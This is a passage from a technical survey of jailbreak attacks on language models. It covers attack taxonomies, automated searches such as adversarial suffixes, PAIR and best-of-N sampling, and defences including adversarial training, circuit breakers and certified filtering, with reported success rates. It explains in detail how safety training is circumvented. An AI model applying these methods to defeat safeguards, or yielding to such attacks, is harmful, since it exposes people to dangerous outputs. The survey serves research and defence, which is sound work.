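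Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, wanted to describe how people steer a model in conversation, partly so that detectors could recognise it. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva 7B, an open model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased statements to extracting a secret word from the system prompt. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. From these conversations and earlier classifications, the researchers derived seven families:

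- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- claims of special privileges
- persuasion
- overloading the model's attention
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals
- data poisoning.

"Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually escalating requests. The name is misleading because it usually refers to tampering with training data.

Most conversations combined techniques. The labels for the seven families add up to 2,296, far more than the number of conversations. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning, against 6.4% when students simply asked. These figures are weak evidence about the families in general because they come from one small model, the students chose their own techniques, and the tasks varied in difficulty. A successful conversation with three labels also counts as a success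 for all three families, even if only one technique made a difference.

Giarrusso and colleagues treat automation as a separate dimension. The students had no time to run automated searches, but they could try strings that earlier researchers had found through such searches. Attacks that relied mainly on one of these strings went into an additional category outside the seven families.

### One attack under four schemes

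In a hypothetical attack, the attacker has a helper model put a harmful request into a fictional setting and translate it into a language that is rare in safety training data. If the target refuses, the helper revises the prompt and tries again in a new conversation. The attacker sees only the text of the responses. The table shows how this attack is classified under the published definitions.

| Scheme | Likely classification | What decides it |
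|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Model-written | The mechanism that matters most |
| Hong and colleagues | Techniques: translation, concealed intent, prompts generated by a model. Vulnerabilities: translation, fictional scenarios | Every label that applies |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Mixed: mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, possibly also lack of robustness | The gaps in training that it exploits |
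| Giarrusso and colleagues | Fictional scenarios; encoding and obfuscation | What the prompt does to steer the model |

Unlike the other schemes, Xu's requires choosing one category for the attack. The attack is model-written if it succeeds mainly because of the helper's revisions, flaw-based if mainly because of the language, and strategy-based if mainly because of the fiction. Because a description doesn't show which of these matters most, an experimenter would have to remove one ingredient at a time and see whether the attack still worked.

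The schemes also differ in how they treat the helper. If a person wrote the same final prompt by hand, the attack would no longer count as model-written under Xu's scheme, and it would lose one label under Hong's. Its classification under Giarrusso's two families would not change, since they describe only the text and the conversation. The task would be the same for a filter that reads single prompts, but not for a provider that looks for accounts with long series of refusals, because only the helper leaves such a series.

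Researchers have the same disagreements over real attacks, such as DeepInception, in which the attacker asks the model for stories nested inside other stories. Xu and colleagues classify it as multi-turn. Peláez-González and colleagues list it among handwritten attacks that use competing objectives. Hong and colleagues label it as concealed intent, and the version they tested sends one fixed prompt, so it was single-turn in their experiments.

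Two further attacks, PAIR and TAP, use one model to write prompts against another. Xu and colleagues put them in the same class, but Peláez-González and colleagues place PAIR under competing objectives, because its prompts give the target a second goal, and TAP under lack of robustness, because it explores many rewordings of a request. Neither placement is wrong, but someone who used the second scheme to choose a defence would prepare differently for two very similar attacks.

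Clear rules can reduce differences in how attacks are classified, but classification still requires judgement. Zhou and colleagues wrote formal definitions for their own scheme, labelled every attack independently and then discussed their disagreements. They still gave many attacks more than one label. PAIR, for example, received one label for imitating patterns of human behaviour and another for drawing the target's attention away from the harmful request.

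### What the classes can predict

A classification is most useful for predicting how a defence will transfer when the defence acts on the property that defines the class. Readability is the clearest example. Some filters measure perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* that these filters work only against attacks that append unreadable strings. A fluent prompt has low perplexity, so the filter misses it whether a person, a helper model or a gradient search produced it. Peláez-González and colleagues grouped the attacks in their robustness class by access, type of change and readability with this kind of use in mind. They left out the search method because defences against a particular search algorithm are harder to design.

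Classes based on vulnerabilities could be more useful for choosing defences, but they have less evidence behind them. Zhou and colleagues match each of their four types of vulnerability with defences. For instance, they recommend safety training in more languages and subjects against unfamiliar inputs, and checks during generation against attacks that control how a response begins. These matches are reasonable, but they follow from the definitions of the vulnerabilities, not from tests of the defences. Hong and colleagues also link attacks to vulnerabilities, but more cautiously. They say the links can suggest where a defence may fail to transfer, but that labels alone do not establish why an attack succeeded.

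An attack's broad class is a poor guide to its performance. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the same filter on the same model eliminated 27% of the successes of one strategy-based attack and 93% of another's. Hong and colleagues found that the ranking of groups could depend on a single attack. On six commercial models with defences in place, attacks that transform the prompt led the other groups by 2.3 percentage points, but trailed by 1.7 points when the researchers left out one attack. The success rate of a single attack can also vary with its setup. Replacing only the helper model raised one attack's success rate on the same target from 27% to 61%.

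One difference between groups remained after these checks. Hong and colleagues counted the requests that a model answered harmfully when asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten them. For attacks that transform the prompt, the share of such requests was 24% on five open models and 5% on the commercial ones. For attacks that split up the request or conceal its intent, it was 21% and 4%. The pattern remained when the researchers removed any single attack. The open models often failed to work out what the rewritten request was asking, so they produced nothing harmful. A low success rate for these attacks may therefore reflect weak comprehension rather than good safety training.

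Giarrusso and colleagues used a taxonomy more directly, by giving it to a detector. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. However, all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the test could not measure false positives. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise jailbreaks, or it may only have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. In a second test, which asked GPT-5 to name the techniques, it identified on average only 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it, so most of the improvement in detection probably did not come from identifying techniques correctly.

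Taxonomies are more dependable as checklists. A developer who has tested only handwritten English prompts can use one to see that the tests haven't covered other languages, long conversations or automated searches. Researchers can also use taxonomies to find gaps. When Peláez-González and colleagues sorted known attacks into their taxonomy in April 2025, they knew of none that exploited competing objectives through images, and they suggested several forms such an attack might take.

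A checklist of separate attack classes leaves out attacks that combine them. Peláez-González and colleagues call these mixed attacks the most persistent threat, because a defence that fixes one weakness leaves the others open. They did not test this, but it follows from their account of the causes, and the students in Italy combined techniques without being told to. Seven families allow 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more, each with many possible wordings, so testing one example from every class covers very few of the possible attacks.

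## Automated search for adversarial prompts

A list of attack classes tells a tester where to look, but each class contains far more prompts than anyone could write by hand. Automated search explores them with a program. For a harmful request p and a set A of prompts that the attacker may send, the program tries to find the worst case:

V(p) = max over x in A of Pr[ Judge(M(x), p) = true ].

Pr is the probability over the model's random choice of tokens. The model is robust on this request if V(p) is close to zero. Nobody can try every prompt in A, but each prompt a search finds gives a lower bound on the maximum. If one prompt succeeds half the time, V(p) is at least 0.5. A search can therefore prove only that the model is not robust.

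### The suffix objective

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave the problem its best-known form. The attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds a string of tokens after it, called a suffix. A program chooses the suffix so that the model's response is likely to open with particular words, which agree to the request and restate it. Write x for the whole input, I for the positions of the suffix within it, and y₁ … y_H for the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is

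L(x) = −log p(y₁ … y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

and the task is to

minimise L(x) over the tokens at the positions in I.

The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin with the desired words, and it grows as those words become less likely. Everything outside I stays fixed, including the request and the developer's instructions.

The same formula can also be used to find a single suffix that works on many requests. The program adds up the losses for several requests and searches for a suffix that makes the total small. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests and then tried the resulting suffix on 100 others. It worked on 98% of them for Vicuna 7B and 84% for Llama 2 7B. Earlier searches had mostly failed on Vicuna, and these results showed that those searches had been weak.

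### Why discrete text makes the search hard

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, such as a slight adjustment to a pixel. A program searching for prompts has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient's prediction is often wrong for a change that large. Zou and colleagues therefore used gradients only to suggest replacements, then ran the model to check which ones lowered the loss.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, so a search can test only a minute fraction of them. It can get stuck at a string that replacing any single token would not improve, even though changing two tokens at once would.

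How robust a model appears can depend heavily on the search algorithm used to attack it. Zou and colleagues used four algorithms to try to make Vicuna output exact harmful strings. Their own algorithm succeeded on 88% of the strings, an earlier gradient method on 25%, and the other two on none. A tester who had only those last two would have recorded perfect robustness.

### A compliant opening is only a proxy for harm

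The attacker wants a harmful answer, but the loss measures only how the answer begins. Zou and colleagues considered maximising the probability of a complete harmful text instead. That would optimise the suffix for a single request and one exact wording of the answer, even though many wordings would serve the attacker. An agreeable opening works for many requests, and a model whose safety training mainly affects the first few tokens will usually go on to give the harmful answer.

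The proxy can fail in both directions. A model may begin with the target opening and then refuse, ramble or answer a different question. Zou and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the target is a single word of agreement and the added text changes the subject to a joke. The model agrees, so the loss is low, but nothing harmful follows. To prevent this, they made the target opening restate the request. The proxy can also miss a harmful answer that begins differently from the target. It probably suits reasoning models less well, since they do not begin with the answer.

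### Transfer in 2023

Computing the loss requires access to the model, which attackers on commercial chatbots don't have. Zou and colleagues therefore optimised suffixes on open models and tested them on closed ones with 388 harmful requests. The first column below shows the share of requests each closed model answered without a suffix. The second shows the share answered with one suffix optimised on Vicuna and a related family of open models, and the third counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked.

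| Closed model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38% | 48% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36% | 66% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |

These models are long out of date, but the results showed that keeping a model closed did little by itself to protect it. Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack may have done well on the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. The PaLM 2 figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, since that model got eight chances to answer each prompt.

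Optimising a suffix for too long on open models can make it transfer less well to closed ones. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the optimisation and declined during the second, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The optimisation had apparently begun to fit the suffix to peculiarities of the open models that the closed ones did not share. An attacker who can see only the loss on the open models therefore can't tell when to stop optimising.

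### Using a second model to search

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, dropped both the gradient and the fixed opening. They restated the problem as

find x such that Judge(x, R) = 1, where R is the target's response to x.

In PAIR, an attacking model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes another prompt. The wording of a refusal can indicate what in the prompt triggered it, so it can help guide the search, much as a gradient would. The attacker needs only black-box access to the target, and the prompts are in ordinary language.

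On a set of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 4% with Llama 2, 3% with Claude 1 and none with Claude 2. Successful searches on GPT-4 took an average of 24 queries, while Chao and colleagues say Zou's gradient search is allotted about 256,000 queries per request. PAIR's averages exclude failed searches, so they make resistant models look easier to attack than they are. Successful searches on Claude 1 averaged 14 queries, fewer than on GPT-4, but 97 of the 100 searches on Claude 1 failed.

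The readable prompts also transferred better in some cases. Prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for 27% of requests, compared with 4% for gradient-based suffixes also found on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the suffixes did slightly better, working for 57% of requests compared with 52% for PAIR's prompts.

This kind of search optimises for the judge's scores, even when they are wrong. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but wrongly counted 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly counted only 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false successes the worse error, so their figures may understate how often PAIR worked.

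Attacking models have since become more capable. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four attacking models against nine targets on 70 harmful requests. For 97% of the requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced a response with the maximum harm score. The most resistant target, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced such a response for only 3%.

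### Repeated sampling

The simplest search uses no feedback except the final verdict. It sends the request again and again until one response passes the judge. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 3,000 attempts it is 95%. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time can therefore look safe in an ordinary test and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

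In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried 159 requests repeatedly, making small random changes to the text each time. Within 10,000 tries for each request, they obtained harmful responses to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending each request once, unaltered, had worked on Claude for only 0.6% of them. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but they counted a response as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

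Success rose much more slowly than the formula suggests. Claude gave harmful responses to 41% of the requests within 100 tries. If all the requests had been equally difficult, 1,000 tries would have been enough for over 99% of them. Hughes and colleagues found instead that the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests with at least one success, roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

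where a and b depend on the model. Claude's two figures imply a b of about 0.3, at which ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side. A success rate of 50% would then become 71%, and after another tenfold increase 84%.

The two formulas are compatible because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a third of the requests succeed with probability 0.1 per try, a third with 0.001 and a third with 0.00001. The average success rate is 22% after ten tries, 55% after 1,000 and 88% after 100,000. Each request follows the first formula, but a harder group starts to succeed in large numbers only after nearly all of the easier group has succeeded. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success probability q behaves like q^(b−1) near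 zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, individual requests followed the first formula. The average for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request to this model succeeded within the budget, so it had no such tail of very difficult requests.

Power laws are useful for forecasting. From the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated it for the more vulnerable models. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent acceleration at large numbers of tries may arise only because the test set is finite and so has a hardest request. Most of its experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, not to the text.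 *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others never succeeded in 100 tries, a pattern that the smooth distribution used in an earlier forecasting method could not fit.

### Why tries are not independent in practice

The 63% figure assumes the attacker knows q. In reality the attacker doesn't, and each failure is evidence that the request is difficult. In the example with three groups, a randomly chosen request has a 3.4% chance of succeeding on the first try. After 1,000 failures, it probably belongs to the hardest group, and its chance of succeeding on the next try is below 0.03%. Multiplying the average failure rate by itself a thousand times doesn't account for this drop.

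Repeated tries can also be too similar. When the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt tends to produce the same response, and Hughes and colleagues gained little from 500 repetitions under that setting. With random token choice, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded for 56% of requests on GPT-4o, about 22 times the rate for unaltered copies. In searches like PAIR, the tries are dependent by design because each prompt builds on earlier failures. Formulas for independent tries also leave out the chance that a provider will notice the attempts and block the account.

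Successful prompts work partly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, only about 20% of the responses were harmful. This may not matter to an attacker who needs one answer, but a tester would be wrong to record such a prompt as a reliable jailbreak.

The judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks has a 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 independent tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, 50% by a stricter model judge, and about 42% by an informal manual review.

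### How the methods compare on later models

Xu and colleagues ran several searches on models released in 2025. The table gives the attack success rate on three of those models, the average success rate when prompts found on one model were tried on another, and the average number of tokens an attack used on Llama 3 8B. The attack in the last row disguises the request as a harmless-looking task and revises the disguise when it fails.

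| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B | Transfer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search guided by token scores | 5% | 0% | 95% | 43% | 444,000 |
| PAIR | 14% | 55% | 80% | 28% | 74,000 |
| Repeated sampling | 5% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 29,000 |
| Disguise as another task | 80% | 27% | 81% | 32% | 5,700 |

The low figures for repeated sampling are consistent with the 2024 results because the budgets were so different. A budget of 29,000 tokens spread over 10,000 tries would allow fewer than three tokens per try. Prompts found by repeated sampling also transfer poorly, as one would expect if they often work by luck.

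Transfer also depends on which model the attacker starts from. On average, PAIR's prompts were 1.34 times as successful on the new models as on the originals. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the original model is better defended than the new one, so even prompts that fail on the original may work elsewhere. They tested only fairly small open models, and the transfer rates may not apply to leading commercial ones.

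### What a failed search shows

A failed search shows only that one method, with one budget, found no jailbreak. The score-guided search found none on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where PAIR succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Neither did well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the disguise attack succeeded in four attempts out of five. An average over many attacks can also hide a model's weakness to one of them. Hong and colleagues tried 16 black-box attacks on GPT-5.2. The average success rate was 4.7%, but the strongest attack, a search that uses a helper model to vary its prompts, reached 41.8%. The second figure is the relevant one for worst-case robustness, and it is only a lower bound on the success rate attackers could reach.

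Failed tries in repeated sampling give a statistical upper bound on the success rate q. If n independent tries all fail, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval for q is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For n = 100 this is 3.6%, the same bound that *Depth, Not Breadth* gives for cases with no observed success. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 tries would all fail about 90% of the time, but an attacker with 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way from the same model, so a different kind of prompt could succeed more often.

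A better search often finds adversarial prompts that an earlier one missed. After the automated suffixes of 2023 had failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got responses to nearly all of them. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised search algorithms, mostly by recombining known ideas. These algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests against an open safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing algorithms.

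A tester can judge a failed search by running the same method on problems with known solutions, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2 in 2023. Adapting the search to the defence in use also makes a failure more informative, but an upper limit on V(p) requires a certificate.

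## Training the model to resist

Developers can also use every jailbreak that a search finds as a training example. They pair the prompt with a refusal and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes likely. Xu and colleagues list 20 defences, of which seven retrain the model itself, more than in any other category. A retrained model needs little extra compute to run, but developers have to repeat the training for each new model.

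### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the search into training, so that the model constantly faces new attacks on its current weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, extend the worst-case objective that Mądry and colleagues used for images to any set T of changes that leave the right answer the same:

minimise over θ: E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ].

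For jailbreaks, x is a harmful request, y is the right response, usually a refusal, and T is a set of ways to disguise the request. The attacker looks for the disguise that maximises the loss L by making a refusal as unlikely as possible, and the developer adjusts the weights θ of the model f to make a refusal likely even with that disguise. If x were always harmful, a model that refused everything would satisfy this objective, so developers also train on harmless requests with helpful answers.

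The inner search takes a lot of computation for text, because the program has to run the model on many candidate prompts and repeat the search as the weights change. R2D2, an adversarial training method, repeats the gradient-guided suffix search of 2023 throughout training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

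Zaremba and colleagues think a more fundamental problem is that nobody knows all of T in advance. Developers can train only on attacks they can generate, so the training loss can become very low while more effective attacks remain.

Training can protect a model much better against some attacks than others, as R2D2 shows. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2 to an ordinary Mistral 7B chat model. The suffix search used in R2D2's training succeeded on 8% of harmful requests against the R2D2 model and 89% against the ordinary one. PAIR, which uses a second model to write fluent prompts, succeeded on 60% and 70%, respectively.

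### Searching in activation space

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by attacking the model's activations. Split the model into two parts, f and g. The first part turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the second turns these into probabilities for the response. The attacker adds a change δ to the activations, no larger than a limit ε, that makes a harmful response ỹ as likely as possible:

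δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

The developer then trains the model to give the refusal y despite that change:

minimise over θ: E[ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y) ].

Activations vary continuously, as pixels do, so gradient-based attacks work well on them. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, changing the activations only at the prompt's token positions. They also attacked the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. The procedure took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

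None of the training attacks used an actual jailbreak prompt, but the training made models more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 9% to 3% and the suffix search's from 20% to 1%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the suffix search's rate to 4% but raised PAIR's to 14%. The judge was unreliable, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes it counted were false. They also found working jailbreaks by hand.

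The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, though its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

The changes to the activations don't have to correspond to any possible text, so training may protect the model against states that no prompt could produce. It may also fail to protect it against prompts that move the activations further than ε allows.

### Circuit breakers

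Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to them. They called the method circuit breaking. It starts with two copies of a model and trains one while leaving the other unchanged. Write rep₀(x) for the original copy's activations on a text x, and rep(x) for those of the copy in training. On harmful texts, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(rep₀(x), rep(x))).

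Training therefore turns the activations away from their usual direction until the two are at right angles, where the cosine is zero. The maximum with zero stops it from pushing them any further. On ordinary texts, a second loss penalises any change:

L_retain = ‖rep₀(x) − rep(x)‖.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the weights are equal.

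The harmful texts were mostly responses without the requests that had prompted them. An aligned model tends to refuse when given the request, so including it would often have prevented the internal states the researchers wanted to disrupt. The ordinary texts included everyday conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues also included refusals to preserve the model's existing tendency to refuse.

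The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded on the Mistral models.

| Attack | Ordinary chat model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 89% | 8% | 11% |
| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| TAP, with prompts from another model | 86% | 69% | 18% |
| Other languages | 34% | 5% | 7% |
| Pre-filling | 95% | 47% | 5% |
| Average of all ten tests | 77% | 32% | 10% |

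Circuit breakers were much better against PAIR, TAP and pre-filling than R2D2, which was slightly better against the attack used in its own training. Zou and colleagues did not train on any of these attacks, but they used examples of attacks to choose the training settings. The results apply to single-turn conversations. Schwinn (2024) later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with an adapted attack on the embeddings, described in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

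The method's effectiveness depends more on the kinds of harm in the training data than on the form of the attack. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model best resisted attacks in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, improved resistance in other categories more than training on cybercrime alone.

Circuit breakers barely lowered Mistral's conversation score, from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.00, but it had learned only from supervised examples, which may explain part of the gap. With circuit breakers, Mistral refused 3.4% of real users' harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and Llama 3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%. For a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, the increase for Llama 3 would mean 40,000 more refusals a day.

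### Making refusals persist

Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, also proposed a remedy. They built training examples in which the response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. For a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r, the objective is to

minimise over θ: E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … h_k) ],

where π is the model's probability and k, the number of harmful tokens before the refusal, varies between examples. When k is zero, this is ordinary refusal training. With larger values, the model learns to stop after it has started to comply. A second term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to what they were.

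These examples resemble pre-filling, so the training should help most against pre-filling and against searches that aim only to make the model begin by agreeing. It is less clear why the training would help with an encoded request that the model doesn't recognise as harmful, because the model may not recognise its answer as harmful either.

Circuit breakers have a similar effect without teaching the model to write a refusal halfway through. They reduced the success rate of pre-filling attacks on Llama 3 from 85% to 3%. In one example, the activations moved away from their usual direction while the model was still processing the pre-filled text. Such text is similar to the training data, which consisted largely of harmful responses. Latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of pre-filling on the same model from 49% to 7% under a different judge, although the training changed activations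 only within the prompt.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Developers can teach a model the rule behind refusals directly, instead of leaving it to infer the rule from examples. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI's version of this approach, a model first answers requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and writes out its reasoning. A judge selects the responses that apply the policy well, and OpenAI trains the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that can see the policy. Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment among the safety methods for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024.

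In principle, such a model can apply its policy to a disguise that never appeared in training. Zaremba and colleagues describe four conditions for this: the model must separate instructions from other text, there must be a policy that settles the case, the model must know that policy, and it must apply the policy correctly to an unfamiliar prompt. They expected more reasoning to help only with the last condition.

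### Results of added thinking time

To test this, Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-mini and the related model o1-preview different amounts of computation for reasoning. They did not adversarially train the models on the attacks in the study. Some tests used arithmetic problems, which have indisputable answers. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven.

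When the attacker filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour, longer attacks worked better. But at any given length, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The rate sometimes rose at first, probably because a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. In one transcript, the model's reasoning raised 42 as a possible answer, then identified the examples as part of the passage it should ignore, and the model correctly multiplied 66 by 53.

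The benefit extended to other attacks. Instructions planted in web pages stopped working in most settings once the model had enough time to reason. The researchers also combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests, and scores for the worst tenth of responses to each request improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty human testers, who did not know which reasoning setting they were attacking, needed an average of 11.0 attempts to jailbreak the model at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at each of the three settings in between.

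More reasoning did not help when an attacking model could reword harmful requests freely; the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many of the requests were for information that also has legitimate uses, and the attacking model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. Answering the reworded prompt might comply with the policy, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the judge and the policy, not a lack of robustness. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but the attacker may still have obtained useful information, and longer reasoning about the same policy would not prevent that.

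Reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. A provider could watch for unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at all but the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

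*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust with more reasoning, but only if attackers could not see the reasoning. If they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A refusal gives little protection if the forbidden material has already appeared in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves this, since attackers may be able to extract it or influence the tools the model uses while reasoning.

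Added reasoning may work best alongside adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that added reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, which included white-box attacks on images, already robust models gained the most. Less robust models also gained when the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes.

For legitimate users, extra reasoning usually improves answers, whereas many other defences make them worse. They pay for it in time and computation.

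### Removing dangerous knowledge

All these methods leave most of the dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers can also remove the relevant material from the training data, so that a successful jailbreak reveals less dangerous information. This involves no training on attacks, and the protection should not depend on which prompt the attacker uses.

The approach is especially attractive for models with published weights, since anyone can train their refusals away. Refusals may also be weak to begin with. NIST reports that in tests by US and UK government evaluators, the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

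Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but kept general coding tasks. To measure the effect, the company gave the model a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and allowed three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a version trained with the security-related data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

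The share of unsolved tasks thus doubled, but most of the ability remained. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since that model. Writing exploits draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing data may work better for dangers that depend on specific facts, but this test cannot show that. The test also measured the model's ability, not how easily a jailbreak could elicit it.

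The released model remained strong at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring how much the cuts reduced the model's usefulness to programmers would also require the score of the version without them.

The harm to security workers is easier to see, because they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders examine old software that rarely gets a security review. A model can, at least in principle, decide whether to refuse based on who is asking and why, but removing knowledge from its weights keeps it from defenders too. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can also try to train that knowledge back in.

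## Guarantees from checking shortened prompts

Developers can test a retrained model only with the attacks they have, and a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules out a whole set of attacks, including any not yet invented. One of the simplest certificates for jailbreaks comes from running a safety filter on shortened copies of each prompt before the model answers it.

### What a certificate states

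A certificate concerns an input x, a set S(x) of altered versions that an attacker may send instead, and a decision D that stays the same for all of them:

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in S(x).

For a jailbreak filter, the guarantee is that it rejects a harmful request x and every altered version of x in the set S(x). The model never answers a rejected prompt, so the attacker's best chance of success over that set, V(p), is zero. If S(x) contains every version of x with an allowed change of up to d tokens, the certified radius is the largest d for which the guarantee holds.

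A search that finds no attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama 3 8B model protected by a perplexity filter. A search that ignored the filter succeeded on 8% of harmful requests. With the same budget, a search aimed at both the model and the filter succeeded on 88%, and a longer search of this kind succeeded on 99%. Any attack thus gives only an upper bound on robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

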